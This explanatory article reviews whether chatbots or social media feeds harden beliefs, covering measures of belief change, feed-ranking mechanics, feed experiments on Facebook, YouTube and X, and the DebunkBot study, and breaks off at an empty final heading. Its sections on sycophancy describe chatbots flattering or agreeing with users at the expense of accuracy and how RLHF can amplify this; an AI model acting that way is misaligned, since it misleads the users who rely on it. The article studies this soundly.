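# Do chatbots or social media feeds harden beliefs more?

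## What does it mean for a belief to harden?

A belief hardens when it becomes more extreme, more certain or more resistant to contrary evidence. People have worried for more than a decade that social media hardens beliefs, because its software chooses which posts each user sees. They now ask whether AI chatbots such as ChatGPT do too, and two opposite answers circulated in 2026.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarizes a year of surveys across 70 countries, concluded that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly than social media does. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme political positions, while the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

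Both claims could be right. The surveyors asked people how certain they felt, while Burn-Murdoch looked at political positions. A person can move towards the centre while feeling more certain.

### What can change in a belief

Suppose Ruth's position on raising the minimum wage is 60 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Her attitude extremity is 10, the distance between her position and the midpoint of 50. If she moves to 75, her extremity rises to 25. If she moves to 40, she has switched sides, but her extremity is still 10.

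Certainty is how sure Ruth is of her position, whatever that position is. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of psychological research on the subject, describes it as a judgement about a judgement. Ruth evaluates the policy, then judges whether her evaluation is correct. The review gives the example of two shoppers who both turn down a salesperson. One found the pitch easy to rebut and walks away surer. The other nearly gave in, could not think of a good reply, and walks away with doubts. They dislike the product equally, so a researcher who recorded only their positions would see no difference. There is no objective test of certainty, so researchers have to ask people how sure they are.

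Resistance is how well a belief holds up when somebody argues against it. It differs from persistence, because a view that nobody attacks can last for years and then give way at the first good objection. People who are certain of a view do tend to resist more, but *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) challenged the use of certainty as a stand-in for resistance. It hypothesized that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, rather than always making the attitude more resistant. For example, someone who is sure that their feelings are mixed may not be hard to persuade.

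Affective polarization is how much more warmly someone feels towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate both sides on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, then subtract the rival side's rating from their own side's. If Ruth gives her own party 80 and the rival party 30, her score is 50. If her rating of the rival party falls to 20, her score rises to 60, even if her view of the minimum wage hasn't changed. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* separates this from ideological polarization, the degree to which people disagree about political issues.

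Some beliefs can also be judged for accuracy. Ruth's preference on the minimum wage rests partly on her values, which have no right answer. But a claim about how many jobs an increase would eliminate has one, even if economists disagree about it. On factual questions the truth is often at one end of the scale, so a moderate belief can be badly wrong, like putting the chance that the Earth is round at 60 out of 100.

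Suppose Ruth spends an hour with a feed or a chatbot. If she moves from 60 to 75, her belief has hardened, measured as extremity. She might instead stay at 60 but feel much surer of it, which is hardening measured as certainty. A study that tracked only positions would miss this. Becoming surer of something true, such as that the climate is warming, also counts as hardening by the definition, though most people would call it learning.

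So whether hardening is a fault depends on whether the hour gave her a good reason to change. If she met a strong argument she had never heard, the evidence may justify a move to 75. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, borrows an example of the opposite case from Wittgenstein, in which a reader goes through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further proof of the headline. The reader grows more confident without gaining any new evidence. That added confidence is unjustified even if the headline is true, because a stack of copies with a false headline would have raised it just as much. The most worrying case is a person who grows surer of a falsehood and then stops checking it, because certainty can lower attention to new information, as *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* notes.

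With two people, we can also ask whether their beliefs converge or diverge. Tom starts at 40, on the other side of the midpoint from Ruth. If Tom ends at 45 and Ruth at 55, they have converged. If they end at 25 and 75, they have diverged. If something instead pushes both of them up by ten points, Ruth moves to 70 and becomes more extreme, while Tom moves to 50 and becomes less extreme, but the gap between them is still 20. A medium can therefore make many people more extreme without widening the gap between them, if it pushes everyone the same way.

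### Selecting posts and generating replies

An algorithmic feed shows posts that a ranking system has chosen and ordered, while a chronological feed lists the newest posts first. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the core of nearly all these ranking systems is a prediction of how likely a user is to engage with a post. Engagement is any moment-to-moment behavior the platform can observe, such as liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Order matters a great deal because most people never reach the bottom of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

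In *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta describes how it ranks posts. The system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models predict what the user will do with each post, such as comment or scroll past it. The system turns those predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. A separate system picks suggested posts from outside the user's connections. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the main feed on X (formerly Twitter) starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, drawn from accounts the user follows and others they don't.

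X scores each post by estimating the probability of a like, a reply, a repost and so on, multiplying each probability by a fixed weight and adding the results. In the weights that X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a provocative post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a pleasant one has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1, the provocative post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and the pleasant one scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.25, so the provocative post ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that X published new weights in August 2026, cutting the one for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. If the weight for likes stayed the same, a reply now counts ten times as much as a like, and the pleasant post ranks higher, with a score of 0.22 against 0.20.

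A system that ranks posts by engagement rather than agreement counts furious replies too, so it may well show Ruth a post she detests.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that composes text piece by piece in response to what the user has written. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat this as the essential difference from search engines and feeds, which filter material that already exists. If Ruth holds an odd version of a common opinion, a feed can offer her only what other people have posted. A chatbot can write a case for her exact version, in her own terms, within seconds. It can equally write the best case against it.

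Training partly determines which of the two a chatbot writes. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people judging the replies even slightly favour those that share their opinions, training can amplify that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically.

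It is less settled how strongly these judgements favour agreement with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of one well-known collection, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so training on what people like does not automatically mean training on flattery.

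The distinction between selecting content and generating it is becoming less clear. X now uses its own language model, Grok, to label and help rank posts, and Meta has announced that it is merging language models with its recommendation systems. For now, users of these feeds still mostly see what other people wrote.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and sycophancy

The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the narrow range of content that algorithmic personalization can produce without the user choosing it. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already share, whatever the cause. Someone who buys one partisan newspaper and follows only like-minded friends has built an echo chamber without an algorithm. The Reuters Institute points out that nobody can identify an echo chamber by studying one platform, because a person who sees a single side on Twitter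 may watch the BBC every evening.

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are simply missing, so exposure to them would help, because the person has no special reason to dismiss them. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so contrary evidence may only confirm their suspicions. Much of the research does not separate the two. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies, using one term for both ideas themselves, and traced much of the field's disagreement to differences in how researchers define and measure them.

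Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency, in its replies, to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. A chatbot can be sycophantic even towards someone who reads and watches a wide range of media. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

In practice, studies use "sycophancy" more loosely. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition as a preference for answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones, which applies only when there is a true answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists other definitions, including supporting a user's political views, endorsing their conduct in a quarrel and failing to question how they framed a problem. Its own experiments define sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not they are correct. Two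 experiments on "sycophantic AI" may therefore have tested quite different chatbots.

### Surveys, audits and experiments

The simplest way to learn whether a medium hardened someone's belief is to ask them. An accurate self-report requires the person to remember how sure they were before, compare that with how sure they are now, and identify what caused the change. Many people struggle even to recall which media they used, as the Reuters Institute points out. Comparing heavy users with light users avoids asking people how their beliefs changed, but people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may have differed from everyone else to begin with.

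An audit examines the system rather than its users, so it cannot show what users believe after using it. Researchers might set up scripted accounts that pose as ordinary users and log what the feed serves them, or put the same political question to a chatbot as a declared conservative and as a declared liberal. Bekavac and Mayer point out that tests from the outside can show that a system behaves a certain way but not why. Reading the code only partly solves this, because in X's published code they found 13 places where the running system depends on something X did not release.

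To show that a chatbot or feed hardens beliefs, researchers need a randomized experiment. They assign people to treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Batista and Griffiths, for example, randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of one chatbot in a game about guessing a number rule. One version was instructed to validate the player enthusiastically. Another was a default chatbot, meaning one with no special instruction to challenge, persuade or validate. In a debunking dialogue, by contrast, experimenters instruct the chatbot to use evidence to argue against a specific false belief, so the results are weak evidence of what a default chatbot does.

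Experiments also have weaknesses. Many are short, and the median player in that game finished in 5.4 minutes. People also drop out, and if more leave one group than another, the groups are no longer alike. In the same study, 16.1% of players in one group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in another. Most experiments also rely on self-report, but in a more reliable form, because researchers ask for people's positions before and after and calculate the change themselves. Some also record behaviour, such as donations, choices with money at stake or accounts followed.

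Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). An SD is roughly how far a typical answer falls from the group's average. If answers on the minimum wage have an SD of 25 points, a treatment that moves people by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

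Some researchers, however, divide by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the answers. If most people shift only a little, that spread may be 10 points, and the same 5-point effect becomes 0.5 SD. An average can also hide hardening. If everyone who began above the midpoint rises 10 points and an equal number who began below it fall 10, the average change is zero, but the two groups are 20 points further apart.

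## Do social media feeds harden beliefs?

Most experiments that altered people's feeds, for periods from about twenty minutes to three months, found little or no change in their political views. Two experiments on X are exceptions. In one, users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on current political issues. In the other, users who saw more hostile political posts felt colder towards the opposing party, and users who saw fewer felt warmer.

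The usual account of how feeds harden beliefs is that a ranking system shows people more of what they already agree with, and seeing so much agreement makes them more extreme. But feeds may be less one-sided than people suppose, and a one-sided feed may not change many people's beliefs.

### How one-sided are feeds?

In a 2018 New York Times article, Zeynep Tufekci went further than Pariser's 2011 book on the filter bubble. Tufekci argued that YouTube recommends more extreme videos as people keep watching, so that videos of Donald Trump's rallies lead to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging lead to ultramarathons. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this the "rabbit hole" and point out that it requires more than a filter bubble does. A site could keep a conservative in a filter bubble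 for years by showing only mild conservative videos that never become more extreme.

The evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes is weaker than their fame suggests. On Google, Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that people engaged with more partisan news than the search engine showed them. On YouTube, Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that recommendations led right-wing accounts to extreme videos. But Liu and colleagues, who review this research, note that the videos became only slightly more extreme. Many YouTube audits also ignored personalization, according to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*. They often followed recommendations from a starting video using an account with no history, which is a poor way to detect a bubble that supposedly forms around a person's history.

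Giving the account a history still doesn't show what its owner would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to find out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar. If YouTube's recommendations pull people towards partisan videos, the rule-following bots should have watched more partisan videos than the person did.

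In an experiment based on 125 people's YouTube histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content, following the site's recommendations led to less far-right viewing than the people's own choices did. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers, who were recommended milder videos than the ones they chose. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage.

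These histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the site that Tufekci described. The experiment also included no left-wing viewers. The algorithm may have influenced even people's own choices, because they could have discovered their favourite channels through recommendations years earlier.

Some audits have found that a platform leans in one political direction. This differs from a bubble because it pushes everyone the same way, so it need not drive the two sides apart. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the videos that TikTok recommended to bots. Findings for YouTube conflict. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports a left lean based on tests with 360 bots, whereas Brown and colleagues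 (2022), who had real users click through recommendations, found a lean to the centre-right.

The best figures on what real users see come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered every active adult user in the United States in the summer of 2020. It used Facebook's own estimate of each user's politics to count how many posts came from friends, pages and groups with the same leaning. The median user got 50.4% of posts from these like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of these posts were not about politics, which made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

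People choose most of the sources in their feeds themselves. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed, which removes the ranking but keeps the friends and pages. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what people saw on Facebook with the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% with the algorithm. Sources from the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. Facebook's ranking therefore slightly increased both shares, and the feed would have been nearly as one-sided without it.

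Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, released bots on Twitter that had no politics but started by following different news sources. The researchers found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed itself, but what a bot saw depended heavily on the political leaning of its early connections.

### Does seeing the other side help?

If one-sidedness hardens beliefs, opposing views should soften them. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this in late 2017 with Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered some of these users $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media organizations on the other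 side. Everyone answered the same ten policy questions before and after the month.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points further to the right, on a seven-point scale, than Republicans who did not. Democrats ended up 0.02 points further to the left, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only 57% of the Republicans accepted, so the effect on those who followed the bot was probably larger. The researchers estimated an effect of 0.19 points for people who followed the bot all month, and 0.60 points for those who also answered every weekly quiz question about its posts correctly, though only 53 people did.

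This became a well-known example of a "backfire effect", in which a challenge to a belief strengthens it. Bail and colleagues were more cautious because they had shown people the views of prominent partisans, who are more polarized than the public. The Republicans may therefore have been reacting to elites rather than to liberal ideas. Seeing more politics in their feeds, from either side, might also have been enough to move them.

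Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who saw more news from the other side came to feel less negative about the opposing party, but their political opinions did not measurably change. This is compatible with the experiment by Bail and colleagues, which measured policy positions, because Levy's positive result concerned feelings. Neither experiment found that seeing opposing views brings people's policy positions closer together.

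### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed them before and after the vote.

Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the algorithmic feed, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge.

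In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues tried to weaken echo chambers by moving posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in about half of the users' feeds from late September to late December. The treated group saw an average of 255 posts a day, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 out of 267 in the comparison group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, rather than from opposing ones.

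The two groups' attitudes barely differed. The eight main measures included ideological extremity, affective polarization and belief in false claims, and seven of the differences were within 0.03 SD of zero. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them. If answers have an SD of 25 points, as in the minimum wage example, 0.12 SD is 3 points on Ruth's 100-point scale. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with strong ideologies or people who had seen a lot of like-minded content before, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

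A third experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that this cut news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but again had no significant effect on polarization.

The dispute over these studies is mostly about who chose the questions and what the results mean. Meta could not block publication and did not pay the lead academics, who had the final say over the analysis plan. Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But according to Iyer, Wagner also concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* warned readers against the interpretation that Meta might prefer. Its first lesson was that chronological feeds may not improve social media.

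That modest reading fits the experiment well, because the experiment compared two ways of arranging Facebook or Instagram. A chronological feed has its own faults, such as showing more untrustworthy content, and algorithms still influence it. Friends who still had the ordinary feed went on resharing posts that the ranking had shown them, and those posts reached people in the chronological group. Some of that group also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content. The null result therefore provides little evidence about how life with ranked feeds differs from life without them.

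### Steering people on YouTube

Liu and colleagues could not change YouTube itself, so they built a similar-looking site with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant started with one video and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some people, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two opposed it. For others, three agreed and one opposed it. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

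The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. But they had little effect on anyone's opinion of the policy and no consistent effect on affective polarization.

The two exceptions both came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right. On Ruth's scale, those would be shifts of 3 and 5 points, which are small but not negligible for 23 minutes of video. Neither shift appeared in the other minimum wage experiment with the same design, so they are weak evidence.

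A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by assigning people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. Some people saw videos that grew more extreme, while others saw videos that stayed at the same level. The escalation made no detectable difference, but moderates who watched a conservative series ended up with somewhat more conservative views than those who watched a liberal one. This helps in interpreting the null results, because it shows that the videos could persuade people and that the survey could detect it.

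The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, although the first three kept about 6,000 of their 7,851 recruits for the final analysis. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their main weakness is that the contrast between conditions was mild. Everyone could pick an opposing video from every set of recommendations, and unlike YouTube's, the recommendation system did not learn from what a person had watched.

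Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran a month-long experiment on YouTube with 2,142 frequent users. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in the background for some of them, adding the videos to their watch history. YouTube then recommended more news to these users, and they watched more of it. Their recommendations also became less one-sided, especially for conservatives. The intervention did not affect how accurately they judged true and false claims, how they felt about the two parties or how much they supported democratic norms.

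### Two experiments on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 users who had previously used the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had previously used the algorithmic one.

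Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Around 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or their affective polarization.

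Switching on an algorithmic feed can change people's opinions, but switching it off doesn't. The researchers' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover through it. Suppose Ruth has used the algorithmic feed for years, and it once showed her a post by a political activist, whom she then followed. When she switches to the chronological feed, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows the accounts she follows. Tom has only ever used the chronological feed, so he first sees the activist's posts when he switches to the algorithmic one. Switching therefore changes Tom's feed more than Ruth's.

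The data fit this explanation. The algorithm showed people 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed did, and it favoured conservative posts. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. If those who had switched it on went back to the chronological feed, conservative accounts would make up a share of it 9 percentage points larger than for people who had never left. People who switched the algorithm off hardly changed which accounts they followed.

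Another possible explanation is that people who use the chronological feed, which users must deliberately choose, react differently to new material. Only 24% of participants had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, that would help explain the null results from Facebook. By 2020, most participants had spent years adding friends, pages and groups, and a change in ranking left those connections in place. Closing an account removes them all, and some evidence suggests that this has a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a later experiment, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced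 self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Whether the algorithm on X hardened beliefs or only moved them depends on whose views changed, because a shift to the right makes a conservative more extreme but a liberal more moderate. In this experiment, Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If that pattern is real, the two parties ended up further apart on the issues, even though they did not like each other any less. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

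Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm on but changed how much hostile political content users saw. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes at once, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence or opposition to cooperating with the other side. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For one group, the extension moved them far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91%. For another, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, raising exposure by 23%. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds were not altered. The experiment included 1,256 people and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds for the last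 seven.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer than their comparison group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The findings are more credible because the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and because about three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. But they asked only about the other party, so they measured one half of affective polarization as defined earlier.

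So why did feelings change in one experiment and not in the other?

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The whole feed, from chronological to algorithmic or the reverse | The position or number of hostile political posts |
| Comparison | People who stayed on the feed they already used | People with X's ordinary algorithmic feed |
| Participants | 4,965 active users, including independents | 1,256 Democrats and Republicans with some politics in their feeds |
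| Length of treatment | About seven weeks in 2023 | Seven days in 2024 |
| Feelings about parties | No significant change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

The results most likely differ because the researchers asked different questions. Piccardi and colleagues asked whether hostile posts change how people feel, and held the rest of the feed roughly constant. Gauthier and colleagues asked whether X's whole algorithm changes how people feel, compared with no algorithm. Switching it on brought in more posts from activists on both sides, but also a good deal more entertainment, and the political share of the feed rose only from about 47% to 50%. The researchers sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, not by hostility, so we do not know how many more hostile posts people saw. If the number was small, both results could be right, because hostile posts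 can make people dislike the other party even if X's algorithm did not add enough of them in 2023 to have that effect.

The Facebook results complicate this a little, because the chronological feed nearly halved uncivil content there without changing feelings. But uncivil posts made up only about 3% of the feeds in Nyhan and colleagues' comparison group, so halving them would remove one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten in every hundred, from people selected for having politics in their feeds. The number of posts removed or added cannot fully explain the results, however, because adding just two or three hostile posts per hundred had about as large an effect as removing nearly ten. Perhaps it mattered that the added posts all came from the user's own side.

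Timing may also have affected the result. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. The anger and sadness that hostile posts caused during scrolling no longer showed up in that survey, and the coldness towards the other party might also fade, but more slowly.

Gauthier and colleagues caution that their result comes from one platform at one time, and that it depends partly on what the platform's owner wants. X is unusually political. Experiments on other platforms would have to test whether switching on the algorithm has a similar effect there.

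### What a null result can and cannot rule out

Liu and colleagues found no sign that a modest increase in one-sided recommendations turned ordinary viewers into extremists within half an hour. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts by a third for three months, and Facebook users did not become noticeably more moderate. Both studies were run well enough to detect such effects. Claims of these effects were common before anyone tested them, and they now look wrong, at least for the average user.

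Averages can hide a small group of people who change a lot. Suppose a feed moves 1% of its users by a full SD and has no effect on the rest. The average then moves by 0.01 SD, which is too little for even the largest of these experiments to detect. But 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020, so 1% would be 2.3 million people. Researchers can look for such people by comparing subgroups, but only if those people share a trait that the survey measured.

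Small effects might also build up. A shift of 0.03 SD over three months is negligible, and Nyhan and colleagues could not have distinguished it from zero on most of their measures. If the same shift happened every three months for five years, it would total 0.6 SD. This is close to a worst case, since the effects of persuasion often fade, but a three-month experiment cannot show whether they would fade or accumulate.

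An experiment's result can also depend on whether the researchers added something to the feed or removed it. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. The results from X support this concern. If the researchers there had studied only users who were already on the algorithmic feed, they would have found no effect and might reasonably have concluded that the algorithm has no influence on political opinion.

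All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. But ranking systems may also influence what people post. If a politician learns that insults attract replies, and that replies bring a larger audience, the insults will reach people in both the treated and comparison groups, as well as people who only watch television. Comparing the two groups would not reveal this effect, however long the experiment lasted.

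The main outcomes in these experiments were positions, priorities, feelings about parties and beliefs about facts. They did not include certainty, so anyone who kept the same position but became more certain of it would have counted as unchanged.

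## Can talking to a chatbot loosen a firmly held belief?

A chatbot can loosen a firmly held belief, at least when the belief is a conspiracy theory and the chatbot is instructed to argue against it. In the best-known experiment, people became about 20% less confident in their theory after talking to the chatbot for roughly eight minutes, and the effect lasted at least two months. Effects in later experiments ranged from about that size to very small.

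Unlike the feed experiments, these measured certainty, by asking people how confident they were that a particular claim was true. Nearly all the claims were false or lacked good evidence, so people who lost confidence usually became more accurate.

### The DebunkBot experiment

Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as a wish for control or certainty, and that believers therefore resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the simpler explanation that believers may never have heard a good enough rebuttal. Believers often know a lot of supposed evidence, and different believers cite different evidence, so a general rebuttal can miss the points that convinced a particular person.

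Suppose Ruth thinks the Moon landings were fake because the shadows in the photographs point in different directions. A chatbot can start by explaining the shadows, whereas an article about why the flag seemed to wave won't help her much.

The researchers ran two experiments with paid American volunteers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, summarized the theory in one sentence. The participant then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50 from the analysis.

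The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. For the debunking group, they gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to abandon the theory. With the control group, the model discussed an unrelated topic, either the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, people rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, they also rated it 10 days and two months later.

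According to the 2024 article, the debunking dialogue lowered confidence by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In relative terms, confidence fell by 21.4% and 19.4% in the debunking groups, compared with 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups. The authors have since corrected the data behind these figures and report that the effects are about the same size.

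If Ruth had started at 80, a 21% fall would take her to 63, and she would still think the landings were probably fake. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint, so most people still leaned towards their theory or were undecided. "It's not a miracle cure," Costello said in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

A lower rating does not always mean less certainty. If Ruth had gone from 80 to 10, she would be more certain than before, but of the opposite view. An average fall of 17 points can include both people who began to doubt their belief and people who became confident that it was false.

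The article also gives the effects as 1.15 and 0.79 SD, far larger than any in the feed experiments. Part of the difference arises because everyone started in the top half of the scale, which keeps their answers close together and makes the SD small. An effect of 16.8 points, or 1.15 SD, implies an SD of about 15 points. With the SD of 25 points from the minimum wage example, the same effect would be 0.67 SD, which is still large.

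Costello and colleagues found no significant change in confidence between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but even when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. In the first experiment, people rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. Average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group, and the two groups were still 5.3 points apart after two months.

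The dialogue weakened belief in nearly every type of theory. Relative to the control group, belief fell by 10.6 points among people who thought fraud had decided the 2020 US election and by 11.8 points among those with a theory about COVID-19. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, for people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview, and larger for people who had more trust in AI and public institutions.

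The chatbot could have achieved these results by making things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. This is good evidence that the model was mostly accurate, but 128 claims are a tiny share of what it wrote in more than a thousand conversations.

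A chatbot told to argue against every conspiracy theory might also talk people out of true ones. About 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their confidence in it did not fall on average, but with so few of them, the estimate ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### Errors in the data

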